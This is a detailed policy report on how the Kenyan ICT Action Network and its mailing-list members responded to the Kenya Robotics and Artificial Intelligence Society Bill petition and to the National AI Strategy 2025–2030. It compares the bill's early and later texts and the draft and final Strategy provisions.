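# KICTANet's positions on Kenya's National AI Strategy and the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill

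## What is KICTANet, and how does it take a position on a proposed law?

The Kenya ICT (information and communication technology) Action Network, or KICTANet, is a technology policy think tank based in Nairobi. In 2024 and 2025, the network and its members responded to two Kenyan proposals on artificial intelligence. One was the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023 (the Society Bill). The Robotics Society of Kenya, a private association, drafted it in the hope that Parliament would create a body to promote and regulate the field. The other was the government's National AI Strategy 2025–2030 (the Strategy). KICTANet's position on either proposal is hard to establish because much of the record consists of members writing to one another on a mailing list.

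### Who takes part

KICTANet began in 2003 as a project of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil-society groups, and became a trust in 2005. An early profile by KICTANet names five founding trustees. Alice Munyua came from the Association, and the other four came from the internet providers' trade body, the education network KENET, Summit Strategies and Inhand. The same profile describes a membership of civil-society groups, companies, development partners, technical people and media. KICTANet's current site adds academia and government to the groups it wants to keep in discussion with each other. Because these groups include companies and officials as well as campaigners, it isn't safe to assume that the network has a single opinion on a bill until it states one.

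KICTANet does four kinds of work. In policy advocacy, it brings interested parties together to compare policy options, then follows what happens to the policy. For capacity building, it runs training and events meant to bring new people into policy debates. A working group researches current and emerging issues to provide evidence for the other work. KICTANet also engages stakeholders at town hall meetings and on its mailing list.

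For its first decade, KICTANet operated as a mailing list. Between 2007 and 2017, subscribers exchanged more than 30,500 messages in over 8,000 threads. That averages about eight messages a day and four per thread, so the typical discussion was a short exchange rather than a drafting session.

June Okal's report on an earlier Kenya Internet Governance Forum, a national meeting on internet policy, lists a nine-member KICTANet steering team that included Grace Githaiga, Mwendwa Kivuva and John Walubengo. The event's partners included Facebook, the telecoms company Safaricom and the Communications Authority of Kenya, which regulates the sector. In August 2016, the Ford Foundation approved a $50,000 grant to KICTANet for dialogue on ICT policy. The grant ended in November 2018, years before either AI proposal existed. None of this is evidence that a funder or partner shaped the network's views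 on AI.

KICTANet also works with the government whose drafts it reviews. The Open Government Partnership's *Safe and Responsible Digital Transformation* lists it among the civil-society partners for a digital governance commitment led by Kenya's ICT ministry. In January 2024, KICTANet joined the civil-society constituency of the Global Network Initiative, an international body that works on technology and human rights, according to the Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Members* (2024).

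### From a draft to a memorandum

Article 10 of Kenya's constitution makes public participation a principle of government, so ministries and Parliament have to consult the public when they make policy and law. In practice, an official body publishes a draft, sets a period for comment and receives written submissions, which Kenyans usually call memoranda. KICTANet takes part by combining individual opinions into a memorandum. It describes itself as a space for translating the ideas of "listers", the list's subscribers, into proposals.

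In the consultation on the draft Strategy, for example, David Indeje, who handles communications for the network, posted KICTANet's *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025* to the list on 17 January 2025. The message linked to the ministry's draft, named the two chapters KICTANet would concentrate on and passed on the ministry's template for comments. Members could reply in the thread or fill in a Google Form, and KICTANet would compile the responses and forward them to the ministry. A follow-up message explained that a usable comment should address one objective or project in the draft, offer replacement wording and justify it.

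When Parliament runs the consultation, KICTANet sends the memorandum there instead, but it can collect comments in the same way. The January call did not specify how staff would compile the comments, including whether members would vote or how staff would treat opposing views. Staff could forward every comment or select among them, and the resulting memoranda would be very different. The compiled memorandum is therefore the source to quote for KICTANet's view, rather than a discussion thread, even one in which everyone agrees.

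### List posts and institutional positions

In this report, an institutional position is a view that KICTANet states in its own name, whether in a submission, in a post on its site or through an official speaking for it. A list post is a message from an individual subscriber. The two are easy to confuse because KICTANet republishes list posts at its own web address.

One page there carries a headline calling on readers to kill the Society Bill. The headline came from an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track tasks, though a reader who arrived from a search engine could reasonably take it for a KICTANet campaign. Collins Omwenga, a young developer, wrote the message, and Wainaina Mungai forwarded it to the list on 1 July 2024. Mungai later wrote that he had invited Omwenga and a fellow developer to join KICTANet, so the call to kill the bill seems to have come from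 people who were not yet members. The text below the headline is a reply in which Mwendwa Kivuva pointed out that Parliament had no such bill before it, only a petition (*Kill the Kenya Robotics And Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023*).

The longer thread, which continues to a post by Mildred Achoch, contains other posts that could be mistaken for KICTANet's own work. Maryanne Njuguna reported that "we all agreed" to push against the Society Bill and a separate ICT bill, but "we" meant the audience of an online discussion hosted by another group, She Code Africa Nairobi. Nine days later, she posted a Google Form asking for clause-by-clause comments on the ICT bill. She Code Africa ran this exercise, though the method looks much like KICTANet's.

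It is also harder to tell whether office-holders are speaking for KICTANet. Kivuva had served on the steering team, but he signed his correction with only his name and city, so it should count as his own. Valarie Waswa wrote to the thread as executive director of She Goes Digital, and she also has a byline on KICTANet's site. A signed article there carries more weight than an email because somebody chose to publish it, but it still gives the author's view unless the text presents that view as the network's.

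List posts are good evidence of which objections were circulating, who raised them and when, but they cannot show that the network adopted an objection. Much of the evidence on the Society Bill consists of such posts.

### A petition is not a bill

The Society Bill reached the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, through a petition. Article 119 of the constitution lets any person petition Parliament on any matter within its authority, and the Speaker must report the petition to the House if no member presents it. According to the official record reproduced by Mzalendo, a site that tracks Parliament, the Speaker announced a petition from Fred Ondieki Sagwe on behalf of the Robotics Society of Kenya. According to a further extract on Mzalendo, Sagwe asked the National Assembly to pass a law establishing the proposed society as a professional body.

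A petition of this sort asks Parliament to legislate, even when the petitioner has already drafted the text. It goes to the Public Petitions Committee, which hears the petitioner and reports back. The Mount Kenya Times' *House Committee Considers Petition On The Proposed Enactment Of A Robotics And* describes one such hearing, where Sagwe told members that the law would regulate the robotics and AI profession. A bill, by contrast, has a sponsor in Parliament. After its first reading it goes to a committee, the public is formally invited to submit memoranda, and members eventually vote. That invitation can be challenged in court. In the High Court of Kenya's *Apiyo v Attorney General & 2 others* (2024), the claimant challenged a notice of 9 December 2023 seeking memoranda on the Affordable Housing Bill, and argued that the Assembly was rushing the law through without meeting the constitutional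 standard for participation.

Petitions often end without a bill. One petitioner wanted Kenya to ban TikTok, but the committee proposed regulating it instead, according to *Inside MPs' strict proposals to regulate TikTok* (Githinji and Thiong'o, 2026). Another petition sought a specific offence of sextortion, meaning blackmail or coercion for sex or with intimate images. The committee dismissed it, saying existing law already dealt with the conduct, according to Radio Generation's *MPs reject move to create specific law against sextortion*.

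So "concluded" in Parliament's list of petitions means that the committee has finished, whether or not the petitioner won. In August 2026 the National Assembly of Kenya (2026) listed Sagwe's petition as concluded, with a committee report tabled on 3 December 2025. The report had been due on 29 February 2024, some 21 months earlier. However, the March edition of the National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) still showed the petition as pending, three months after the reported tabling date. The most likely explanation is a late update, because at least two unrelated petitions also went from pending in the March edition to having a report dated 3 December 2025 in the August one.

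Outsiders blurred the distinction from the start by treating the bill as live legislation. *Kenya*, a notice from the legal news service DataGuidance, announced that the bill had been "introduced to National Assembly". Kapiyo (2024) forwarded a news report to KICTANet's mailing list under the headline *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill*.

### What Kenyan law already covered

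The Data Protection Act, 2019 was already in force when both proposals appeared. It governs how organisations handle personal data, and it created a Data Protection Commissioner to enforce the rules and hear complaints. Its most important provision for AI gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them significantly, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* by the law firm CMS. This would apply, for example, to a lender whose software rejects applicants with no human involved.

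The word "solely" limits that right, since a firm can argue that an employee who approves the software's output has made the decision. A data law also doesn't cover every harm from AI. A badly built warehouse robot, for example, may injure somebody without processing any personal data. CMS notes that consumer protection and cybercrime law can also apply, but it found no dedicated AI law in force and no regulator responsible specifically for AI.

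The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 counted the Act as progress in a period when freedom of expression declined overall, in its *Kenya Shadow Report on the ACHPR 2026* (2026). The chair of the National Assembly's ICT committee has called it inadequate, citing Worldcoin, a project that scanned Kenyans' irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, according to Radio Generation's *MP Kiarie pushes for parliamentary oversight on AI*. Anyone proposing a new AI regulator therefore has to explain why the Commissioner's office could not do the job with wider powers. CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, has raised that question about the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, a later and separate proposal.

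### Three terms

Soft regulation means guidance, standards and codes of practice instead of binding law with penalties. The draft Strategy that KICTANet circulated proposed starting with soft regulation and writing an AI statute "as AI matures in Kenya". This approach is attractive because officials can revise a code much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. However, if a firm ignores the code and harms someone, that person may have no binding rule to enforce.

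A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which firms test products under relaxed rules while the regulator learns. CIPIT prefers the Datasphere Initiative's definition to the one in the AI Bill 2026. The Bill describes little more than a controlled environment for testing under oversight, while the Initiative adds that the trial should help identify risks and develop suitable rules before wider release. Without that purpose, a sandbox can become just an exemption from the rules for the firms admitted to it.

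Rights-based AI governance starts from people's legal rights, such as privacy, equality and redress, and places duties on those who deploy AI, for example to assess a system's effect on human rights before using it. KICTANet's mission statement also includes the phrase "human rights based approach", but there it means that officials should make policy openly and with everyone affected taking part. A government could consult widely and still adopt rules that give an individual no remedy, so support for the process does not determine what the rules should contain.

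### Timeline, 2023–2026

- 19 September 2023: Sagwe (2023), in *Proposed Legislation for the Establishment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, circulates the Society Bill by email.
- 30 November 2023: The National Assembly records the petition for the Society Bill (DataGuidance dates the Speaker's announcement to 29 November).
- 7 February 2024: Victor Kapiyo posts the news of IT experts' objections to KICTANet's list.
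- 8 April 2024: The Kenya Bureau of Standards releases a draft AI code of practice, as the newspaper Nation reports.
- 1–2 July 2024: List members discuss how to stop the Society Bill.
- 3 August 2024: The state science commission warns against haste in NACOSTI's *Why AI and Robotics Sector Needs Smart Regulations Urgently* (2024).
- 17 January 2025: KICTANet asks its members for comments on the draft Strategy.
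- 27 March 2025: The government launches the final Strategy.
- 10 April 2025: Marianne Kitany moves a motion for an AI regulatory framework, which Mzalendo (2025) lists as adopted.
- November 2025: Work begins on a national policy for AI and emerging technologies, by CIPIT's account.
- 3 December 2025: The Public Petitions Committee tables its report on the Society Bill petition.
- 19 February 2026: Date of the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, in Kenya Law's *Bills*.
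- April 2026: A Senate committee reviews the AI Bill and takes public comments, as Techweez (2026) reports.
- June 2026: The AI Bill is still a proposal, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).
- 20 August 2026: The National Assembly lists the Society Bill petition as concluded.
- December 2026: Target date for a public participation law in Kenya's open-government plan.

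## What would the Robotics and AI Society Bill have done, and why did KICTANet's members object?

The Society Bill would have created a statutory body, the Society, to both promote and regulate robotics and AI in Kenya. At least two versions of the text exist, and they differ on licensing, which caused most of the anger. Under the early version, which critics attacked in February 2024, firms needed a licence and risked prison without one. A later version, which is online under the name of the Robotics Society of Kenya, has no licence requirement.

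### The drafters' case

Fred Sagwe is a classroom teacher and the co-founder and chief executive of the Robotics Society of Kenya. In a letter he circulated in September 2023, Sagwe argued that AI could put people out of work and invade their privacy, and he mentioned the criticism of Worldcoin. He expected the European Union's AI Act to become a model for other countries. He thought Kenya needed a professional body that would encourage research while upholding ethical standards and protecting public safety.

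The letter's list of the Society's functions is almost entirely promotional, covering research, training and cooperation with other organisations. Sagwe mentions regulation only further down, describing a body "mandated to regulate" practitioners as well as promote their work. The letter does not mention the licences or fines in the attached bill.

Kiprono (2024), in *Kenya's AI regulatory model must consider global trends, human rights*, compared the proposed professional society to the Law Society of Kenya, which oversees legal practice. This model is difficult to apply to AI because, while it's fairly clear who is practising law, a shopkeeper who adds a chatbot to a website is using AI without belonging to any profession.

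### What the later text contains

The online copy of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023) gives the Society six office bearers: a chairperson, a vice-chairperson, two secretaries and two treasurers (clause 7). Each must be a Kenyan citizen with three years of management experience and a degree focused on AI and robotics (clause 8). They serve a three-year term, renewable once. No clause empowers an outside authority to choose them, and clause 11 lists appointing officers among the Society's functions. The text reserves no seat for the government, consumers or the Data Protection Commissioner.

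Clause 11 would give the Society its main powers, which are to write national standards, inspect organisations for compliance and enforce an industry code of practice. The Society would also advise the minister responsible for ICT. Clause 20 would require the government to set up a second body, a national robotics and AI commission, to develop and implement "policies and regulations" for the same field. The bill does not set out how the two would divide the work. The government would also have to fund a research centre and a training programme.

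Under clause 21, Kenya's 47 county governments would pay for local AI development, and each could pass its own law setting criteria for registering the industry.

Clause 22 sorts AI into three levels of risk. Within the high-risk level, it bans facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring and systems that manipulate behaviour. Other high-risk systems need risk assessments, human oversight, bias checks and proper records. Developers of moderate-risk systems must tell users that AI is involved and address the risks they identify, while low-risk systems face minimal rules. The clause has no test for deciding a system's level. It reads more like notes on the EU's AI Act than like legislation, and even includes a line stating that it "takes effect in two years, allowing time for adaptation".

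Any Kenyan could join the Society for free as an individual member, but partnerships, sponsors and patrons would pay (clause 23). The Society's money would come from Parliament, fees, and gifts that the finance minister approves (clause 24). A later clause mentions "audit" in its heading but doesn't appoint an auditor.

The only offence left in this version is an office bearer's failure to disclose a conflict of interest, which carries a fine of up to KES 500,000, seven years in prison or both. A company that ran facial recognition on a Nairobi street would be breaking a ban, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

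### Did firms need a licence?

The early text of the bill provided for licensing by the Society. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* (2024) quoted a clause allowing the Society to grant licences and another setting a fine of up to one million shillings. The Business Daily article that Kapiyo forwarded to the list also described a licence, a prescribed fee and a prison term of up to two years. An undated blog post, *The Kenya Robotics and AI Society Bill 2023*, adds that holders would have had to renew their licences every year and that the Society could refuse or revoke them. The post is furious in tone, but its quotations are consistent with what the journalists reported.

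Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* contradicts this, stating that the bill contained neither the fine nor the prison term. The most likely explanation is that Techpoint had a different copy, since TechCabal quoted the wording of the penalty, which suggests that the clause was in the copy it used.

The signature date on the last page of the online copy is 4 September 2023, but the text cites a draft cybercrime amendment bill of 2025. Someone therefore changed the text after the signature date, probably well after the arguments of 2024.

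| | Early text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The Society grants it and holders renew it yearly | None |
| Operating without a licence | Up to KES 1 million, two years in prison, or both | No offence |
| Membership fee | The Society sets it | Free for individual Kenyans |
| Education of office bearers | Secondary certificate | Secondary certificate and a relevant degree |

These changes address several of the critics' complaints. The critics were reading the earlier wording, so the changes don't show that they misread the bill. It is unclear whether the drafters ever gave Parliament the new version.

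### From a committee room to the mailing list

The most detailed public criticism came from the American Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Its delegation met the National Assembly's ICT committee on 6 February 2024, at a session for Safer Internet Day. Alex Gakuru, who led the delegation and teaches at the Kenya School of Law, asked for the bill to be withdrawn until its sponsors had consulted more widely. According to the article that Kapiyo shared, Gakuru warned of "a national disaster" and predicted that the bill would be challenged in court because it was poorly drafted. He also complained that the bill was not based on any government policy, and that it created "offices and taxes" while neglecting AI. TechCabal attributed that last remark to another witness, Elizabeth Mutua.

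Mutua, a computing lecturer at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, told the MPs that Kenya lacked public datasets for building AI, that the bill was unclear about the place of women in the field, and that no Kenyan university offered a degree in AI. The drafters later added a degree requirement in response to the complaint about underqualified office bearers. Given Mutua's last point, few Kenyans might be able to meet it, at least until universities offered more specialised courses.

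The committee's chair, John Kiarie, replied that MPs would consider these concerns during public participation. However, the Speaker had sent the petition to the Public Petitions Committee rather than Kiarie's, according to the parliamentary record on Mzalendo.

Victor Kapiyo posted the article to KICTANet's list the next morning without comment. Waudo Siganga replied that he had not heard of the bill and asked for a copy. Ali Hussein answered, "Don't bother!" He had noticed terms from agriculture and the cotton industry in the text, and he asked how people who could not clean up a borrowed document expected anyone to trust them with AI. His message carried a disclaimer that such views were personal. Another reply in the thread provided a copy of the bill.

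Hussein's complaint was about the bill's substance as well as its proofreading. In the licence clause that TechCabal quoted, the Society grants the licence, but a "county executive committee member" decides the conditions. That would make sense in a law on crops, where county officials might license local dealers, but it makes little sense for software. Even the later text gives the Society power over AI "by-products", which must meet the standards of the international market.

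The July 2024 discussion was larger but dealt less with the bill's text, and nobody cited a clause. After Wainaina Mungai forwarded the call to kill the bill, Judith Owigar asked whether any group was working on a response. Valarie Waswa offered to contribute, and Kelly Ogwoka suggested a WhatsApp group. Maryanne Njuguna said the She Code Africa audience feared that new legislation would "kill the tech sector". Kivuva corrected the belief that a bill was before Parliament and told members they could send petitions to the Clerk of the National Assembly, individually or as a group.

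Mungai hoped the developers behind the campaign would pursue the matter through KICTANet, but the network does not appear to have issued its own statement on the Society Bill. The documented objections from its list therefore came from individuals. Only Hussein's dealt with the bill's wording, and the case against licensing came mostly from people outside the network.

### Licensing as a barrier to entry

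AI Kenya, a group that supports data science in the country, called the bill a "severe threat to innovation", TechCabal reported. An opinion piece that NACOSTI published in August 2024 accused the drafters of gatekeeping because the bill would restrict who could practise or research AI. The early text strongly supports the objection about practice, since the Society could refuse or cancel a licence, and running an unlicensed business could lead to a prison sentence. The claim about research is harder to support because the registration clause that the blogger quoted covers carrying out a business.

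Suppose two founders in Nakuru build a phone app that diagnoses maize diseases from photographs of leaves, and they want to sell it in Nakuru and Narok counties.

The founders would first have to work out whether the early text covered them. The registration clause, as quoted in *The Kenya Robotics and AI Society Bill 2023*, applies to the business of "a robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) society or association". Read literally, that covers bodies like the Robotics Society of Kenya but not an app company. Business Daily, however, interpreted the bill as covering anyone in the business of robotics or AI. Because a wrong guess could lead to prison, the founders would probably assume that the bill applied to them.

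They would then register with "the government in which the business is to be undertaken", which presumably means the county. They would also apply to the Society for a licence, pay its fee and accept any conditions a county official thought appropriate. To sell in two counties, they would first need two registrations and one or two licences. They would also have to renew every year. If the Society treated the founders as practitioners in their own right, each of them might need a licence too.

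The founders would have paid for permission to operate, but none of the quoted clauses would have required anyone to check whether the app identified the right disease. The farmer would have been no better protected against losing the crop to a wrong diagnosis.

Under the later text, the founders would not need a licence. If their app were classed as moderate risk, they might have to tell farmers that software makes the diagnosis. Nakuru and Narok could still pass separate registration laws, so part of the original problem remains.

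TechCabal likened the Society Bill to an ICT practitioners bill that Parliament passed in June 2022 and President Uhuru Kenyatta declined to sign. Both bills would have required practitioners to get a licence. The ICT bill also required them to hold a degree, which would have shut out self-taught people. No account of the early Society Bill mentions a degree requirement for ordinary practitioners, so a self-taught programmer could have qualified by paying the fee, if the Society chose to approve them.

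When Sagwe appeared before the Public Petitions Committee, he answered that the bill would strengthen the profession "without necessarily curtailing innovation", The Mount Kenya Times reported. Dropping the licence addressed the objection better than this assurance did.

### A private association as regulator

Some critics believed that the Robotics Society of Kenya was trying to become the regulator. Business Daily corrected its story on this point, explaining that the powers would go to a new body separate from the existing association. TechCabal's article also confuses the two, describing firms as registering with the Robotics Society of Kenya.

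The correction is right about the text, but the drafters helped cause the mistake. Sagwe's letter labels its attachment as a bill for "the Establishment of the Robotics Society of Kenya". The letter also describes the association's flagship project, a solar-powered computer lab in a shipping container, and its enthusiasm for teaching chess. The later text includes both among the new Society's 30 statutory objects, along with promoting a universal basic income and putting a data centre in every county. A private group is free to ask Parliament for what it wants, but this one proposed a public regulator with the group's own programmes written into its mandate and no independent process for choosing the regulator's leaders.

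MPs also noticed the problem. Marwa Kitayama, the member for Kuria East, asked Sagwe whether the bill had a hidden purpose, since industries rarely ask to be regulated. According to The Mount Kenya Times, Sagwe answered that the drafters were borrowing from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That comparison gives his case little support, because the GDPR relies on independent public authorities to supervise companies, while the Society would have been a professional body that promoted the industry it inspected.

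### Overlap and vague definitions

The drafters anticipated the complaint that existing agencies already covered parts of the field. Clause 11 requires the Society to develop and enforce its code together with the ICT Authority, the Data Protection Commissioner's office, the civil aviation and communications regulators, and the Bureau of Standards. But the bill has no rule for deciding whose view prevails if two of them disagree, for example about a delivery drone that films people's gardens. The overlap inside the bill is worse, because the Society, the national commission and the counties would all make rules, and clause 22 adds "independent national supervisory bodies" that no other clause creates.

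The bill's definitions are loose enough to cause trouble in practice. It defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks "typically associated with human intelligence", which would include a spam filter and perhaps a chess program. A practitioner is any person or entity "involved in the field". The bill defines "Society" twice, the second time as "the Society of Directors of the Society". Clause 7 makes the Society consist of its office bearers, but under clause 10 a member who becomes an officer of the Society loses the seat, so read literally, the six office bearers would lose their positions as soon as they took them up.

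The bill's vague wording mattered most in the early text, which included penalties, because people need to know what counts as a crime to avoid committing it. In the later text, the same wording would mainly cause confusion and litigation. Gakuru's criticism that the bill neglected AI is also weaker now, because clause 22 addresses AI directly, if roughly.

### Consultation

Gakuru's delegation told MPs that people working in AI and robotics had no part in any stage of the drafting. Sagwe's circular only partly answers this complaint. He sent it 15 days after the date on the bill, and he offered clarifications and asked for help introducing the text, but did not ask for amendments. Siganga's surprise in February 2024 suggests that news of the bill had not spread widely, though one subscriber's reply is weak evidence.

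This objection was legally premature because no MP had yet sponsored the bill, but it was sound in practice because a professional body needs the profession to accept it. The newspaper Nation later wrote that the draft never won support from government, regulators, civil society or the private sector. Clyde & Co's *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024) called it "a pivotal step forward", but a law firm's briefing doesn't show that the people who would have had to join supported it.

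### The petition's outcome

The Public Petitions Committee sent its December 2025 report to the petitioners, but the National Assembly of Kenya's tracker does not record what the committee recommended. As of 20 August 2026, the entry showed neither a House vote nor notice of one. The entry for the TikTok petition, by contrast, records a debate and the adoption of the committee's report in February 2026.

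In October and November 2023, the Assembly also received similar petitions for laws to regulate credit professionals, geophysicists and bankers. The petition about bankers came on the same day as Sagwe's. Committees reported on all of these petitions between September and December 2025, but the tracker shows no House vote on any of them.

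## What did KICTANet ask of the National AI Strategy, and what did the final text say?

KICTANet asked its members for comments on the draft Strategy and promised to compile them into a submission, but it does not appear to have published that submission. Its requests to the ministry, if it made any, are therefore unknown. The draft and final Strategy are both public, and their main governance and ethics proposals are nearly identical.

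### Five days for comment

Work on the Strategy began in April 2024, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. The final document, the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), describes three opening workshops, whose participants voted for a smaller working group. Researchers then ran interviews, focus groups, town halls and an online survey. The public got a full draft to comment on only after these steps.

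The ministry's file name dates that draft to Tuesday, 14 January 2025. Written comments were due on Sunday, 19 January, according to the ministry's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. A list member, A. Mutheu, sent subscribers the link on the first day, and Ngumi (2025) quoted the message in a brief thank-you note, *Invitation to Review the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030*. KICTANet's own call followed on Friday morning. Anyone who waited for it had to reply that day or over the weekend, early enough for KICTANet to compile the replies.

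Each comment had to include exact replacement wording and a reason. The draft, the *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025* (2025) by the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, was 70 pages long. Chapter 5 alone proposed 86 "flagship projects", its term for the actions under each objective. A lawyer who already knew the subject could probably have rewritten two or three of these in a weekend. It would have been much harder in that time to check the proposals against existing law, consult people outside the list, or settle a disagreement between, say, a telecoms company and a privacy campaigner.

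The earlier consultation makes the short window less serious, but it doesn't replace a proper comment period. People who answered the survey or attended a town hall discussed priorities and concerns, but they couldn't object to the wording of a draft the ministry hadn't written yet.

It is also hard to tell what the ministry did with the comments. CIPIT refers readers to the Strategy's methodology section for details of the consultation, including the call for comments, but that section doesn't mention the written submissions. It describes two validation workshops, one for the public sector and one for people working in AI, and reports that participants "were largely in agreement". Neither of the Strategy's annexes lists the comments or the ministry's responses. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy* dates the launch to 27 March, less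 than ten weeks after the deadline for comments.

### KICTANet's submission

KICTANet's call focused on chapter 4 (the Strategy's foundations) and chapter 5 (strategic decisions). A follow-up message suggested concentrating on chapter 5 and included its tables. In KICTANet's thread, neither staff nor members criticised the draft or proposed amendments. Some members may have answered through the Google Form, but KICTANet does not appear to have published those answers.

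The choice of chapters reveals little about what KICTANet wanted. Chapter 5 covers broadband, chip manufacturing, work visas, regulation and redress, so a submission on it could have addressed any of these. The call describes the draft warmly, for example as a "roadmap" for keeping Kenya competitive, but this was an introduction for members who had not read it and isn't evidence that KICTANet endorsed the draft.

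Mutheu's list post comes closest to a documented opinion. In it, Mutheu asked for a strategy that was "robust" and "flexible" and that encouraged innovation "without stifling creativity". These requests were too general to test against the final text.

KICTANet publicises some of its submissions. On 25 April 2025, it sent the government a memorandum on a draft cybersecurity strategy, and the technology site Techweez covered it the next day (Sama, 2025, *KICTANet Pushes for Changes to Kenya's Draft Cybersecurity Strategy*). The lack of anything similar for the AI Strategy could mean that KICTANet received too few comments to send a memorandum. It could equally mean that KICTANet emailed one to the ministry without announcing it.

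The final Strategy's list of collaborators does not name KICTANet. It lists AI Kenya, which had called the Society Bill a threat to innovation, as both a working group member and a town hall organiser. KICTANet may still have made a written submission, since the list covers people who helped produce the Strategy and has no section for those who sent comments.

In June 2025, more than two months after the government launched the 2025–2030 Strategy, KICTANet signed a memorandum of understanding with two technology firms, MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems, to help develop a national AI policy. The agreement can't be evidence that KICTANet shaped the Strategy, although Waweru (2025) wrote in *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy* that the partnership would guide the Strategy's formation.

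### The governance and ethics proposals

The draft Strategy put legislation near the end of the process, whereas the Society Bill would have started with a statutory regulator. The Strategy's first step was a national policy on AI and emerging technologies (item 5.1.1), which would set out the government's position in more detail than a strategy does. Officials would "proactively" introduce soft regulation (5.3.3) and write an Act "as AI matures in Kenya" (5.3.4). Regulatory sandboxes would inform the rules and standards (5.3.5).

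The weak point in this sequence is the word "matures", because the draft sets no test for maturity, such as a level of adoption or a number of serious incidents, and no date by which the government must decide. A minister could therefore postpone the Act indefinitely without departing from the Strategy. The draft does set deadlines elsewhere, allowing five years to build three data centres and a semiconductor plant.

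The draft also proposed a national AI risk and safety institute (5.2.3). The proposal is a single line that specifies no budget, legal powers or reporting arrangements. Depending on how the government filled in those details, the institute could test systems before hospitals use them or only publish guidance.

Two items under the ethics goal dealt more directly with people whom AI might harm. Public bodies would have to assess the ethical impact of AI technologies (7.1.1), and citizens would get a way to complain and seek redress (7.1.4). The mandatory assessment is compatible with soft regulation because a government can instruct its own ministries without waiting for Parliament, but it would not apply to a private bank or employer.

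| Item | January 2025 draft | March 2025 text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | National policy on AI and emerging technologies | Same wording | Kept |
| 5.2.3 | National AI risk and safety institute | Same wording | Kept |
| 5.3.3 | Soft regulatory framework | Same wording | Kept |
| 5.3.4 | AI and Emerging Technology Act "as AI matures" | AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act, on the same condition | Kept, with a new title |
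| 5.3.5 | Regulatory sandboxes to inform rules and standards | Same apart from grammar | Kept |
| 7.1.1 | Mandatory ethical impact assessment for the public sector | Same wording | Kept |
| 7.1.4 | Complaints and redress "mechanisms", with "CAJ/Ombudsman" as an example | One "mechanism", with the Commission on Administrative Justice named in full | Kept, with minor edits |

Chepkorir (2026) reports in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* that the ministry has since begun drafting the policy promised in the first item, with KICTANet among the collaborators.

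### What changed elsewhere

The edits to neighbouring items were more substantial. The draft proposed enforcing safety standards through conformity assessment, or checking a product against a written standard. The final text adds "safety audits", but it joins the two terms with a slash and doesn't specify whether a developer would face one or both. It also adds "monitoring and oversight mechanisms" to its description of the governance framework, without assigning the oversight to anyone.

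The final text adds a commitment to define "AI rights", presumably meaning people's rights in relation to AI. The draft's glossary listed data privacy without defining it. The final version defines it and ties it to the constitutional right to privacy. The introduction now includes a warning about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance.

The clearest addition is item 7.2.5, a framework for including women, people with disabilities and other underrepresented groups in AI. New indicators would track the share of women and of people with disabilities in the field.

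Even if KICTANet's submission were found and contained this exact request, that would not show that KICTANet caused the change. United Disabled Persons of Kenya had organised one of the Strategy's town halls, so the idea could have come from that event, the working group or someone else's written comments. Better evidence would be distinctive wording that appeared first in KICTANet's submission and then in the final text, or a ministry record explaining why the ministry accepted the amendment.

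### Following the redress item

Item 7.1.4 of the draft proposed complaints and redress mechanisms "for citizens to report AI-related concerns". It gave as an example the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman, which handles complaints about public administration. The final text spells out the Commission's name but still lists it only as an example, so the government has not committed to using it.

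Suppose a state agency uses software to estimate how much students' families can pay for university. The software puts a student from a poor family in the wrong income band, so the student gets a smaller loan.

Under item 7.1.1, the agency should have assessed the software before relying on it. But neither version of the Strategy requires the agency to publish the assessment or to tell applicants that software helped set their loans. The student may see only the loan amount and have no reason to suspect a software error.

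If the student does find out, they would have somewhere to report the problem under item 7.1.4. The item does not specify who would investigate, how long they would have, or whether they could order the agency to recalculate the loan. Its title includes "redress", but it only describes citizens reporting problems. Chapter 4 of the final text also lists redress among its guiding principles without describing a remedy.

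The Data Protection Act's right against automated decisions might also help the student, but only if the software acted alone. A new complaints system would be most useful where an employee had approved the result, so it would need to cover decisions that people make with the help of AI, which Item 7.1.4 does not address.

If a private lender had made the same mistake, an ombudsman for public administration would be the wrong place to complain. The final text does not limit citizens' "AI-related concerns" to public services, but the only complaints body it gives as an example deals with the public sector.

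The Strategy's indicator for this group of items makes matters worse, because both versions measure success by a reduction in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI. A good complaints system would probably increase reports at first, because people would know where to send them, and so it would score worse than a system nobody had heard of. A more sensible measure would be how many complaints the responsible body resolved, and how quickly.

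### Two outside assessments

Without KICTANet's comments, a direct comparison with other organisations' views of the Strategy is not possible. However, two assessments of the launched Strategy raise problems that a line-by-line comparison with the draft would not reveal.

Research ICT Africa, a digital-policy research organisation, published the first, Akello and Chetty's *Decoding Kenya's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*. The paper credits the Strategy with including human rights protections and environmental commitments, but calls for a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, collective data rights, stronger democratic oversight and more ecological accountability. Research ICT Africa published this criticism even though the final Strategy lists one of its staff, Diana Nyakundi, in the working group.

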